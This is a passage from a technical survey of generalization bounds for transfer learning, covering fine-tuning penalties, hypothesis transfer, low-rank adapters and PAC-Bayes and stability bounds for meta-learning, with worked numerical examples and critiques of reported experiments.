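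McNamara's comparison uses 499 hidden units, σ² = 0.1 and q = 2/3, and lets both the source risk and ε go to zero. The divergence is then 166 with transfer, against a limit of 5,156 from scratch. With 10,000 target labels, the penalties are 0.09 with transfer and 0.51 from scratch. The 0.51 overstates the advantage of transfer, because the formula for the divergence gives only half as much for the hidden weights, which lowers the penalty from scratch to 0.37. Letting ε go to zero is a bigger problem. If the inputs are spherically normal, the second condition forces the hidden weight vectors to be orthogonal. With σ² = 0.1, the noisy network then errs with probability at least about 0.2 on any input, so ε cannot come close to zero.

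### A penalty for leaving the source weights

The analysis suggested a training method. Ordinary weight decay penalises large weights. McNamara and Balcan add a penalty for moving away from the source, so that layer j contributes

(μ₁(j)/2)·‖W(j) − Ŵ(j)‖² + (μ₂(j)/2)·‖W(j)‖²

to the training loss, where W(j) holds the layer's weights and Ŵ(j) their source values. The strength μ₁ should fall from the lower layers to the upper ones. Two image tasks may well share edge detectors, while the combinations of edges that matter are likely to differ.

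They tested the method on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. The source task was to tell a random half of the classes from the other half. The target task used a different split, and the overlap γ is the share of the first half that stayed together. At γ = 1 the tasks are identical. The networks had 50 hidden units and trained on 500 target examples, after 50,000 source examples for the digits or 15,000 for the messages. The penalty tied the lower layer to its source weights and pulled the upper layer towards zero. Test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten trials, was as follows:

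| Method | Digits, γ = 0.6 | Digits, γ = 0.8 | Digits, γ = 1 | Messages, γ = 0.6 | Messages, γ = 0.8 | Messages, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 88.4 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned with the penalty | 91.9 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 62.3 | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Frozen representation, new head | 87.5 | 92.3 | 97.3 | 52.2 | 69.6 | 83.3 |
| Source network unchanged | 67.4 | 85.6 | 98.1 | 55.5 | 70.7 | 83.6 |

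Fine-tuning was the best method for the digits whenever the tasks differed. On the messages at γ = 0.6, it only matched training from scratch, while the frozen representation scored ten points lower, a clear case of negative transfer. McNamara's explanation is that hidden units trained on the digits tend to encode single digits, which are useful for any split, while those trained on the messages tend to encode groups of newsgroups, which are useful only for some splits.

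The experiment is weak evidence for the penalty itself. It has no comparison with fine-tuning that starts from the source weights and uses ordinary weight decay, so the gain could come entirely from the starting point. The networks also did not meet the theorem's conditions, because they used sigmoid units instead of sign units and no noise was added.

### Pulling least squares towards a source model

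Hypothesis transfer learning is an older approach that also penalises moving away from the source. The learner has no source data, only a finished source model f′ and m labelled target examples. *Theoretical Guarantees of Transfer Learning* (2018) describes the least-squares version, which fits the errors that the source model makes on the target. It chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/m)·Σ (yᵢ − f′(xᵢ) − w·xᵢ)² + μ·‖w‖²

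and predicts f′(x) + w·x, with the correction w·x cut off at a fixed size. If f′ is linear, this amounts to least squares with a penalty on the distance from the source weights.

Kuzborskij and Orabona analysed this method in 2013 through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the learned model changes when one training example changes. A good source model makes the method stable because it keeps w small. At w = 0 the objective equals the average squared error of f′ on the target sample, so the chosen w must satisfy μ·‖w‖² ≤ R̂_T(f′). With an error of 0.04 and μ = 0.1, ‖w‖ cannot exceed 0.63. Their bound therefore depends on the source model's target risk, and the gap it allows between the learned model's risk and its estimate seems to vanish when the source model's target risk is zero.

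The bound needs no divergence between the two input distributions. Redko and colleagues show in their overview that the learner can estimate every term in the bound. A modest number of target labels is enough to estimate the source model's risk, which was not true of the joint error λ.

An exact calculation shows how the source model's risk enters. Suppose there are 100 features, 1,000 target examples and noise of variance 1, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, both in the population and in the sample. Least squares on the target alone has an average excess risk of 0.1. Let s be the excess target risk of a linear source model. With the best choice of μ, which is 0.1/s, the average excess risk falls to

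0.1·s/(0.1 + s)

With the best μ, the excess risk is 0.009 for s = 0.01, 0.071 for s = 0.25 and 0.098 for s = 4, so a well-tuned penalty never does worse than ignoring the source. But the learner has to know s to choose that μ. If s is 4 and the learner sets μ to 0.4, the best value for s = 0.25, the excess risk is 0.38, almost four times as high as without the source.

In *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014), Kuzborskij and Orabona pointed out that their first bound assumed a single fixed source model with no adjustable weight, so a learner given an arbitrarily bad one could not exclude it. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (2023) extended the stability analysis from least squares to the losses used in classification.

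Stability analysis also applies to training without an explicit penalty. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) analyzes the algorithm that trains most networks. For convex losses and a single pass over the data, its bound depends on the risk at the starting weights, so a learner with several source models can start from the one with the smallest bound. Networks do not have convex losses, and the corresponding bound for them involves the curvature of the loss, which can take too much computation to be practical.

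### Distance and curvature

For deep networks, several bounds depend on how far fine-tuning moves the weights from their starting values, rather than directly on the number of weights. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil proved one in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020), using Rademacher complexity instead of a prior. It compares favourably with earlier bounds for convolutional networks. They argue that transfer helps because a good starting point lets training change the weights less.

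Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the effect of a change in one layer depends on the layers above it. If each of ten ReLU layers can stretch its input by a factor of up to 2, a small change in the first layer's output can grow by a factor of up to 2⁹ = 512 by the last layer. Li and Zhang treat feedforward networks of any depth in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021). Their posterior is a normal distribution centered on the fine-tuned weights, and a central step of the proof limits how much this random variation in the weights can raise the loss.

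The noise level σ creates a trade-off that a rough calculation makes clear. Let D be the distance travelled and T the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures its total curvature. Near a minimum, noise raises the loss by about σ²·T/2. The PAC-Bayes penalty, without its logarithm, is D/(2σ√m). With the best σ, the two add up to

1.5·T^(1/3)·(D/(2√m))^(2/3)

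With 10,000 labels and D = 1, this is 0.09 for T = 10 and 0.44 for T = 1,000. So if two networks have moved equally far, the flatter one can have a much better guarantee. Ju, Li and Zhang build curvature into the distance measure itself in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*.

### The objection to distance

Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021), argue that the distance from the source weights does not determine how well fine-tuning works. Their simplest case is noiseless linear regression. The source labels are x·θ_S, the target labels are x·θ_T, and pre-training has found θ_S exactly. Gradient descent starts from θ_S and fits all m target examples perfectly, where m is smaller than the number of features.

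Each gradient step is a combination of training inputs, so the weights never change in directions at right angles to all of them. The fine-tuned weights are therefore

P⊥θ_S + P∥θ_T

where P∥ projects onto the directions that the sample spans and P⊥ onto the rest. In the sampled directions the model has learned the target, and elsewhere it still has its source weights. Its risk is ‖Σ^(1/2)·P⊥(θ_T − θ_S)‖², where Σ is the covariance of the target inputs. The difference between the tasks matters only in the directions that the sample missed, and it matters more where the inputs vary more.

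Shachaf and colleagues simulated fine-tuning on inputs with 1,000 features, with a variance of 1.5 in 50 directions and 0.3 in the other 950. They compared two pairs of tasks that were equally far apart, one differing only in the high-variance directions and the other only in the low-variance ones. Before fine-tuning, the first pair had five times the risk of the second. With very few examples, the second pair still had lower risk. As the sample grew, the risk of the first pair dropped sharply and reached zero well before 1,000 examples. In their general bound, the part of the risk due to high-variance directions falls as m^(−1.5), where m is the number of examples, and the part due to low-variance directions falls as m^(−0.5). Quadrupling the number of examples therefore divides the first part by 8 and the second by only 2.

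They also took networks trained to distinguish one pair of MNIST digits, such as 2 and 3, and fine-tuned them to distinguish another, such as 5 and 6, with 10 to 30 target examples. Across 20 such transfers, the squared distance between the tasks accounted for 62% to 69% of the variance in accuracy, and their own bound for 69% to 89%. Distance therefore predicted accuracy fairly well here, but not as well as their bound, and the gap was smallest with 30 examples.

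Depth further weakens the link between task distance and risk after fine-tuning. Shachaf and colleagues analyse deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no activation function in between. If the target is a scaled copy of the source, θ_T = α·θ_S, then in the limit of infinite depth fine-tuning reaches zero risk from a single example, however far apart the two tasks are. A one-layer model's risk is ((α − 1)/α)² times what it would be if training started from zero. This ratio is 81% for α = 10 and 900% for α = 0.25, so in the second case starting from the source model does harm.

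The same setting shows why freezing can hurt. If pre-training starts from weights close to zero, the layers of a deep linear network line up so that the first one passes on a single feature, x·θ_S. A head on top of a frozen first layer can only rescale this feature, so it learns nothing about a target orthogonal to the source.

The objection doesn't invalidate the PAC-Bayes bounds, but it undermines the use of distance as an explanation. A prior with equal noise in every direction cannot reflect that some directions matter more than others. Distance has a similar problem in ReLU networks. If the units have no bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 moves the weights a long way without changing the network's predictions.

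### Networks with very many hidden units

Mean-field analysis describes a network with one hidden layer by the distribution of its units' weights. Because the order of the units doesn't matter, training amounts to choosing this distribution as the number of units grows. *Understanding Transfer Learning via Mean-field Analysis* (Aminian, Szpruch and Cohen, 2024) applies this to transfer, with a KL penalty in the training objective. The analysis starts from the fact that the expected gap between target risk and target training error equals the expected change in loss on an example when it is swapped into the training set. Each of the m target examples has a weight of 1/m in training, so the gap shrinks as 1/m, a rate that doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, provided that the model's sensitivity to a single example stays bounded.

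Aminian and colleagues call one of their two methods fine-tuning, but it keeps the parameters shared between the tasks fixed and trains only those specific to the target, so it is a frozen representation in the sense used so far. Their other method is the weighted mix of source and target examples discussed earlier. When every example counts equally, the gap shrinks as 1/(m + n), but a small gap does not ensure a low error on the target. With 200 target and 100,000 source examples, the gap may be tiny while the training error on the 200 is high, because the source examples dominate the fit. The rates for both methods hold on average over samples, so they do not give a guarantee for one particular sample.

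### Low-rank adapters

Large language models have so many weights that people often fine-tune them through adapters. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Bounds based on counting trained parameters are therefore more promising for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

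Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, study feedforward networks in which one of the two factors is random and stays fixed. For a loss between 0 and 1, with high probability, the gap between risk and empirical risk is at most

24·√(q·A/m) + √(8·ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ)))/m)

for all adapters at once. Here q is the number of trainable weights, which is proportional to r, and A depends on the depth and, through a logarithm, on the size of the weights. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units, one output and rank-4 adapters has q = 804. Even if A were only 1, bringing the first term down to 0.1 would take 46 million examples.

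This bound depends on the pre-trained weights only through the magnitude of the largest one. It would be just as good for an adapter on a useless network with the same size and largest weight, because it limits only the gap between true and empirical risk. The empirical risk is still needed to judge whether transfer works. Kratsios and colleagues also announce a matching lower bound of order 1/√m, but it matches only in the sample size m, not the rank, and the theorem as printed gives a weaker lower bound of 1/m.

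Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, obtains a faster rate under the stronger assumptions that the best correction has a rank r* no larger than r and that the risk curves upwards around it like a parabola. With m examples, the excess risk of an adapter on one d × d matrix is then of order r·d/m, up to a logarithm, which is the familiar ratio of trainable weights to examples. For d = 4,096, r = 8 and 10,000 examples, r·d/m is 3.3, before multiplying by a constant of at least 32,768.

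The more useful result concerns the choice of rank r. If r is too small, part of the correction is missing and more data cannot restore it. If r is too large, the plain empirical minimiser fits noise with the extra rank. Suppose d = 512, there are 10,000 examples, and the true correction has rank 8 with all its singular values (the strengths of its separate components) equal to 1. Rank 4 then leaves an error of at least 2, while rank 8 gives an error of order 0.4 and rank 64 an error of order 3.3.

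Arunan J also argues that the error of a suitably regularised estimator depends on the true rank, however large r is. This contradicts the paper's lower bound, which is of order r·d/m for every estimator with rank up to r. The lower bound can hold only when r equals the true rank, since an estimator can always leave the extra rank unused. In 168 training runs with the small language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa, validation loss fell and then rose as rank increased in all three combinations of model and task, and the rise was statistically significant in two.

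Two other papers apply general theorems to adapters. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) compares LoRA with its variants using a PAC-Bayes bound and a mutual-information bound. Mutual information measures how much the learned adapter depends on its training sample, and it equals the average KL divergence from the best possible fixed prior. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes limit on the rank, giving r < 32 for a model with 7 billion weights and 52,000 examples. That limit is doubtful because a rank-32 adapter on a single matrix of the size the paper assumes has 393,216 trainable weights, more than seven per example. A guarantee that scales with the number of weights would therefore be vacuous.

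### Four sources of error in an adapter

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, compares an adapter with the fully fine-tuned version of the same model. The adapter sits in only a few components of the network, such as attention heads, and the question is how much is lost by leaving the others alone. The analysis uses activation patching, which runs the original model and replaces the outputs of the chosen components with those of the fully fine-tuned model on the same input. The adapter's excess risk over the fully fine-tuned model is at most

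L·(localisation error + approximation error) + estimation error + optimisation error

where L limits how fast the loss can change with the model's outputs. For the standard loss of language models, L is √2.

- Localisation error is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and those of the fully fine-tuned one. It is small if the chosen components carry most of what fine-tuning changed.
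- Approximation error is the average distance between the patched model and some adapter that imitates it.
- Estimation error is twice the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over all permitted adapters. Bounds like that of Kratsios and colleagues belong here.
- Optimisation error is the amount by which training misses the lowest possible empirical risk.

The proof again uses the triangle inequality, with the patched model as the intermediate point. If the engineer uses the training data to pick the components, the bound on the estimation error must cover every possible choice. This adds little when the list of components is short. For example, there are 134,596 ways to choose 6 of 24 blocks, which adds only about 12 to the logarithmic term in a union bound.

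Asiaee did not measure the localisation and approximation errors, so the bound has no numerical value for any real model. The experiments test the bound's logic indirectly on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights. Full fine-tuning on 1,024 examples made the reference answers more probable. Patching five of the 408 components recovered 93% of this improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and patching sixteen recovered 69% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

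Good localisation did not produce better adapters. Asiaee placed LoRA adapters with the same number of trainable weights in the blocks that patching had singled out, in random blocks, in blocks chosen by two other rules, and in all blocks at a lower rank. On MMLU the methods were almost level. On GSM8K, adapters in all blocks did best. Every method, even at its best setting, left 12% to 13% of the improvement unrecovered there, although patching all 408 components had recovered all of it. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, every method at its best setting had a lower test loss than the fully fine-tuned model, so the excess risk, which the theorem bounds, was negative. These results come from weak models. After full fine-tuning, accuracy on MMLU was 24%, no better than guessing among four options, and 89% of the improvement there came from predicting where the answer ends.

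## How is a meta-learner's risk on a new task bounded?

A PAC-Bayes bound for fine-tuning needs a prior that does not depend on the target labels. In the previous section, that prior came from one source network. If the clinic already has labelled photographs for forty other eye conditions, it can use all forty tasks to choose a starting point, or a set of shared layers, that suits tasks of this kind. A guarantee for the forty-first condition needs an assumption that connects it to the other forty.

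### Tasks as random draws

Most of this theory still uses an assumption that Baxter (2000) introduced in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. A task is a probability distribution over labelled examples, and a task environment is a probability distribution over tasks. The assumption is that the t source tasks, each with n labelled examples, are drawn independently from one environment, and that the new task is drawn from the same environment. In one of Baxter's examples, character recognition, each task is to tell one character from all the others.

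In domain adaptation, the source and the target were two fixed distributions with no assumed relationship, so the bound had to include the divergence between them and λ. Meta-learning bounds contain no distance between tasks because they treat the new task as another random draw from the environment that produced the source tasks, much as a new photograph is treated as another draw from the distribution that produced the training set. The bounds hold even if the tasks have little in common. In that case the learner finds nothing that works well on all the source tasks, and either its error on them or the penalty for adapting to them is high. The learner can compute both. The clinic no longer has to assume that λ is small, but it does have to assume that its new task is a random draw from the same environment.

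The quantity to bound is the transfer risk. For a learning procedure A, such as "fit a head on these features" or "take ten gradient steps from these weights", it is

transfer risk(A) = E_D E_S [ R_D(A(S)) ]

where D is a task drawn from the environment, S is a sample of n examples from that task, and R_D is the risk on it. The average therefore runs over the task that turns up, the examples the learner gets and the fresh examples on which it has to predict.

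Baxter bounded a smaller quantity. His learner chooses a hypothesis class, such as all the networks that share a particular representation, from a family of classes. He scored a class by the lowest risk any member reaches on a task, averaged over the environment. Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, pointed out that a low score does not guarantee good predictions, because the learner may not find the best member from a finite sample. In the extreme case, the class of all functions contains a perfect predictor for every noise-free task, so its score is zero, but 200 photographs do not help the learner find that predictor. Baxter therefore needed a second theorem, an ordinary single-task bound, for learning the new task within the chosen class.

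For a network whose representation has W weights and k outputs, Baxter's conditions for an accuracy of ε are, up to constants and logarithms,

t ≥ W/ε² and n ≥ (k + 1 + W/t)/ε²

Each source task needs enough labels to fit its own head, plus a share of the labels needed to learn the representation. With W = 10,000 and k = 10, the sum k + 1 + W/t is 261 for 40 tasks, 21 for 1,000 tasks and 12 for 10,000 tasks. It would be 11 if the representation were known in advance. For networks of threshold units that learn a fixed set of tasks, Baxter proved a lower bound on n of the same form.

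The condition on the number of tasks is much stricter, requiring about a million tasks at ε = 0.1. Baxter could not show that so many are necessary and suspected they are not. In an experiment he ran with Peter Bartlett, features learned on 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others, even though the features had several hundred thousand parameters.

### From unseen tasks to the training error

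Pentina and Lampert's *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (2014) bounds the transfer risk. The learner carries its experience from task to task as a prior P over predictors. A fixed base learner takes P and a sample S and returns a posterior Q(S, P), from which it draws its predictions. The meta-learner chooses P using the source tasks.

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound can't guide the choice of prior, because it holds only for a prior fixed before the data arrive. Pentina and Lampert treated the prior itself as random. Before seeing any task, the meta-learner fixes a hyperprior 𝒫, which is a distribution over priors. After seeing the source tasks, it chooses a hyperposterior 𝒬. For a new task, it draws a prior P from 𝒬 and passes it to the base learner. The bound then follows in three steps.

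1. *From unseen tasks to source tasks.* Count each source task together with its sample as a single observation. The loss of a prior P on this observation is the true risk of the posterior that the base learner builds from it. The t observations are independent and come from the same distribution as the new task, so a PAC-Bayes inequality applies to them as it would to t photographs. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the transfer risk exceeds the average true risk on the source tasks by at most

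   (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + 1/8 + ln(2/δ)) / √t

2. *From true risk to empirical risk.* Pool the t·n source examples. Given the tasks, they are independent, though they have different distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the average true risk exceeds the average empirical risk by at most

   (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + Σ KL(Qᵢ‖P)) / (t·√n) + (1/8 + ln(2/δ)/t) / √n

   where Qᵢ is the posterior for source task i and each KL(Qᵢ‖P) is an average over priors drawn from 𝒬.

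3. *The union.* Each step fails with probability at most δ/2, so both hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the two gaps add up.

Only step 1 uses the environment. The learner can compute every term in the final bound, so it can search for the 𝒬 that minimizes the bound. For linear predictors, Pentina and Lampert obtained a least-squares method with a penalty for moving away from a central weight vector determined by the source tasks. A second version learns a small set of shared features.

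Suppose now that the number of tasks grows while n stays fixed. The gap in step 1 vanishes. In step 2 the sum over tasks grows as fast as the t that divides it, and what remains is

(average KL(Qᵢ‖P) + 1/8) / √n

With an average divergence of 2 and 200 labels per task, the remainder is 0.15, whether the clinic has a thousand source conditions or a million. The base learner is fitted to the same samples used to measure its error, so its empirical risk tends to be too low on every task. Averaging over more tasks removes random errors but not this shared tendency to underestimate. Unlimited labels per task also leave a remainder if there are only forty tasks. The gap in step 1 is then at least 0.60 at δ = 0.05, because forty tasks give limited information about the environment.

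### A learned prior for the weights of a network

Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, tightened this bound and trained networks with it. In step 2 they apply the single-task theorem to each source task separately and then take a union over the t tasks. This lets them use the sharper square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound at both levels. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all 𝒬 at once, the transfer risk is at most the average empirical risk plus

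(1/t)·Σ √( (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + KL(Qᵢ‖P) + ln(2tn/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ) + √( (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2t/δ)) / (2(t − 1)) )

A divergence of 100 on a task with 10,000 labels adds about 0.07 to the bound, where the older form added 1. The table below gives the total that each bound adds to the empirical risk for δ = 0.05, KL(𝒬‖𝒫) = 5 and KL(Qᵢ‖P) = 20 on every task. The divergences would usually be far larger for real networks.

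| Source tasks | Labels per task | Pentina and Lampert | Amit and Meir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 1.43 | 0.35 |

The remainder for small samples has shrunk but not disappeared. In Amit and Meir's bound, the task-level part rises from 0.31 at forty tasks to 0.35 at a million, because the union bound has to cover more tasks.

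Their prior gives each weight of the network its own mean and variance, both learned from the source tasks. If prior and posterior have the same variance for a weight, moving that weight's posterior mean by 0.1 from the prior mean adds 50 to the KL divergence when the prior's standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.005 when it is 1. The prior therefore penalises moving away from the source weights, with a strength the learner sets for each weight. This partly answers the previous section's objection to distance-based bounds, that equal noise in every direction cannot reflect which directions matter. Training uses gradient descent to minimise the bound over the prior and all t posteriors together.

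Amit and Meir built two environments out of the MNIST digits. In one, each task shuffles the ten labels. In the other, each task swaps 200 pairs of pixel positions. The meta-learner saw five source tasks in the label environment and ten in the pixel environment, with 60,000 examples each, and then learned new tasks from 2,000 examples. One of the rival methods was MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to adapt to a task. These are the test errors in per cent, averaged over 20 new tasks:

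| Method | Shuffled labels | Swapped pixels |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary network | 2.82 | 7.65 |
| From scratch, randomised network | 2.27 | 7.92 |
| Fine-tuned from one source network | 1.07 | 7.95 |
| One source network, hand-picked layers frozen | 0.69 | 6.57 |
| MAML | 1.16 | 3.77 |
| Learned prior, Amit and Meir's bound | 0.91 | 3.40 |
| Learned prior, Pentina and Lampert's bound | 82.8 | 74.9 |

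Training with the older bound barely improved on the 90% error of guessing among ten digits, because the bound's complexity terms were so large that they outweighed the empirical risk. On swapped pixels, training with the tighter bound gave about half the error of every single-source method. On shuffled labels, freezing all layers but the last gave the best result, but this requires knowing beforehand that only the labels change.

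The learned variances show that the meta-learner learned on its own which layers to adapt. When labels changed between tasks, it gave the lower layers small variances, which nearly froze them, and left the output layer free to change. When pixels moved, it left the lower layers free and nearly froze the output layer. With shuffled labels, the learned prior did worse than training from scratch after one or two source tasks and began to help at three.

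The experiment is weaker support for the theorem itself. The theorem covers new tasks that come with samples of the same kind as the source tasks, but here the source samples were thirty times as large as the new tasks' samples. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so the source tasks must have reused them, and their samples were not independent. The paper's formula for KL(𝒬‖𝒫) also omits the number of parameters in the prior. If the hyperprior's standard deviation is ten times the hyperposterior's, each parameter adds about 1.8 to the divergence. With 100,000 parameters and ten tasks, the environment term is about 100. The bound worked well as a training objective, but it gave no guarantee for these networks.

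The 2025 multi-task method from the section on frozen representations trains only a few coordinates for a new task, which keeps that task's share of this quantity small.

### Stability instead of a prior

Maurer's approach needs neither priors nor randomised predictors. Its simplest case is a meta-learner that picks one of K fixed procedures, say ten settings for fine-tuning. For each setting, it trains on n − 1 examples of a source task and tests on the one left out, repeats this for every example, and averages the error over all t tasks. Then it picks the setting with the lowest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the transfer risk of the chosen setting, for samples of n − 1 examples, is at most this average plus

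√( ln(K/δ) / (2t) )

This is the formula for a finite number of candidates, with tasks in place of examples. For ten settings and δ = 0.05, it gives 0.26 with forty tasks and 0.05 with 1,000. The formula does not include the number of labels per task. No test example is used to fit the predictor it tests, so the error estimates are not systematically low and the bound needs no extra term to correct them. Small samples still weaken the guarantee if the procedure adapts badly from few examples, because the measured error is then high.

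A meta-learner that relies on training error needs a further condition. Maurer uses algorithmic stability, at two levels. Deleting one example from a task's sample may change the loss of the resulting predictor by at most β. Deleting a whole source task may change the training error that the learned procedure reaches on any sample by at most β′. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

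transfer risk ≤ average empirical risk + 2β′ + (4tβ′ + M)·√( ln(1/δ) / (2t) ) + 2β

The proof splits the transfer risk into the expected training error on a new task and the gap between that error and the true risk. Stability across tasks controls the expected training error, and stability within a task limits the gap to 2β. With β′ = 1/t, β = 1/n, M = 1 and n = 200 labels per task, the added terms total 1.03 for 40 tasks and 0.21 for 1,000, and they fall towards 2β = 0.01 as t grows. This remainder is much smaller than those in the PAC-Bayes bounds because the transfer risk is an average over samples, so the proof does not have to allow for an unlucky sample.

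Not every learner is this stable. Least squares with a penalty of strength λ on the size of the weights has β = 2/(λn) in Maurer's setting, and its loss can reach 1/λ. At λ = 0.1 and n = 200, the remainder 2β is 0.2 on a loss that can reach 10. Maurer also gave a meta-learner that meets both conditions. It fits a regression to each source task and uses their predictions as extra inputs for the new task's regression. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (Farid and Majumdar, 2021) combines stability within each task with PAC-Bayes across tasks.

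### Where to spend a labelling budget

Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues (2021) extended Maurer's theorem to three popular methods for learning from a few examples in *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning*. MAML and Reptile learn starting weights, while prototypical networks learn a representation and assign each input to the class whose average features are nearest. MAML and prototypical networks split each source sample, adapt on one part (the support set) and measure the error on the other (the query set). Reptile adapts and measures its error on the whole sample. In *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020) also used stability to analyse training with such splits.

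For the methods that split, the gap between transfer risk and training objective is of order

L′²·T′·√( ln(1/δ) / t )

where T′ is the number of meta-training steps and L′ limits how fast the objective can change. For Reptile, there is an additional L²·T/n, where T is the number of adaptation steps and L limits how fast the loss can change. It is the same kind of remainder as before, and more tasks do not remove it. With a fixed number of labels to buy, MAML should therefore do better on many tasks with few labels each, and Reptile on fewer tasks with more labels.

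Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested this with a budget of 300,000 labels on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and mini-ImageNet. Each task had five classes with one, three or five labelled examples per class, so more examples per class meant fewer tasks. As predicted, MAML did best with one example per class and Reptile did best with five. The usual way of testing such methods hides this difference because it generates more than ten million tasks from the same labelled images.

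The ranking of the methods also depends on the data. With 30,000 labels on Omniglot and one example per class to adapt from, Reptile reached 73.3% accuracy, MAML 83.3% and prototypical networks 84.8%. On handwriting data where each user is a separate task, with 50,000 labels and five examples per class, Reptile reached 84.3%, MAML 76.0% and prototypical networks 77.1%. Al-Shedivat and colleagues think Reptile probably did better there because it learned from all of each user's labels, while the other methods set some aside.

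These experiments support the direction of the theory's predictions but not their magnitude. With 100,000 meta-training steps and 10,000 tasks, T′/√t is 1,000 before any constants. For methods that split each task's data into support and query sets, the bound also doesn't depend on the size of the support set, although larger support sets consistently helped MAML and prototypical networks when the number of tasks stayed the same.

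### Finding the layers that tasks share

*A Theoretical Framework for Deep Transfer Learning* (Galanti, Wolf and Hazan, 2016) analyzes Baxter's quantity for feedforward networks. In its terminology, a simplifier is a learner that takes the source samples and returns a smaller hypothesis class that is nearly the best in a given family for new tasks. With networks, each setting of the shared lower layers defines one class in the family, and training these layers jointly on all source tasks, with a separate head for each task, is a natural simplifier.

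They consider networks whose units output only a sign. Let I be the number of shared weights and J the number of weights specific to each task. On average over the source data, the largest gap between a class's score on new tasks and its average training error on the source tasks is at most

(4 + √(I·ln(e·t·n))) / √(2t) + (8 + √(4J·ln(2en))) / √(2n)

The bound has one term for the shared weights, which shrinks as the number of source tasks grows, and another for the head, which shrinks as the number of labels per task grows. For the small network from the earlier sections, with 50 weights below the head and 5 in it, the head term alone is 0.99 at 200 labels per task. Reducing the shared-weights term to 0.1 takes about 56,000 source tasks.

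The formula is more useful for deciding how to divide a fixed number of labels among tasks. Ignoring logarithms, the ratio of tasks to labels per task should be about I/J, the ratio of shared weights to task-specific ones. With a million labels and ten times as many shared weights as specific ones, this gives about 3,200 tasks with 320 labels each. Sharing more layers leaves fewer weights to fit on the new task, so the new task needs fewer labels, but the number of source tasks must rise roughly in proportion to I.

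Galanti and colleagues also give a geometric example of how knowing the shared class helps, and of when the source tasks can't reveal it. Each task is to recognise the points of a disc centred at the origin, in a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space, and all tasks use the same plane. The class of all such discs has VC dimension 2. If the learner knows the plane, it only has to find the radius, and the VC dimension drops to 1. But if every source disc has a radius below 1 and every example lies more than 1 from the origin, all the source labels are negative and the learner finds out nothing about the plane. The source tasks then don't help it learn a new disc of radius 2.

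This can happen in a version of their model where the source rules may be any members of the shared class. It is much less likely if the tasks are random draws from one environment. When many source discs have all been small, a new disc of radius 2 would be rare and would contribute little to an average over tasks.

### What an average over tasks leaves out

The clinic wants to know its risk on one disease, but the transfer risk is an average over all the diseases it might have met. If 95% of tasks in the environment end with a risk of 0.02 and the rest with 0.5, the transfer risk is only 0.044. Baxter noted that Markov's inequality limits how common the bad cases can be. For example, if the transfer risk is 0.05, at most a quarter of new tasks can end with a risk of 0.2 or more. This does not show whether the clinic's own disease is among them, so the clinic needs to test the model on labeled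 data held out from the new task.

The transfer risk is also defined for a particular sample size. Galanti and colleagues criticised Pentina and Lampert's analysis for treating the new task's sample as the same kind of draw as the source samples. If the source conditions have 10,000 photographs each and the new one has 200, the bound describes a learner with far more data than the clinic has. The clinic could use only 200 photographs from each source condition, but the remainder would then be larger. Galanti and colleagues instead bound only the quality of the shared class, so the head must be learned from the new task's labels under an ordinary single-task bound.

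The bounds also assume that the data the model is used on come from the same distribution as its adaptation sample. Chao, Ye and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning* that the analyses of Baxter and Maurer don't apply if the distributions differ, for instance if the clinic adapts its network to photographs from one camera and then uses it with another.

The theorems cover only new tasks from the environment. Their probability statements also assume that the source tasks were drawn at random, which is rarely true of real collections. If a clinic has labels for forty conditions, it is probably because they are common or easy to recognise. A rare disease with subtle signs then comes from outside the environment that produced those forty, so the guarantee does not cover it, even if the clinic adds more common conditions.

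## Does fine-tuning give a meta-learner an advantage over a frozen representation?

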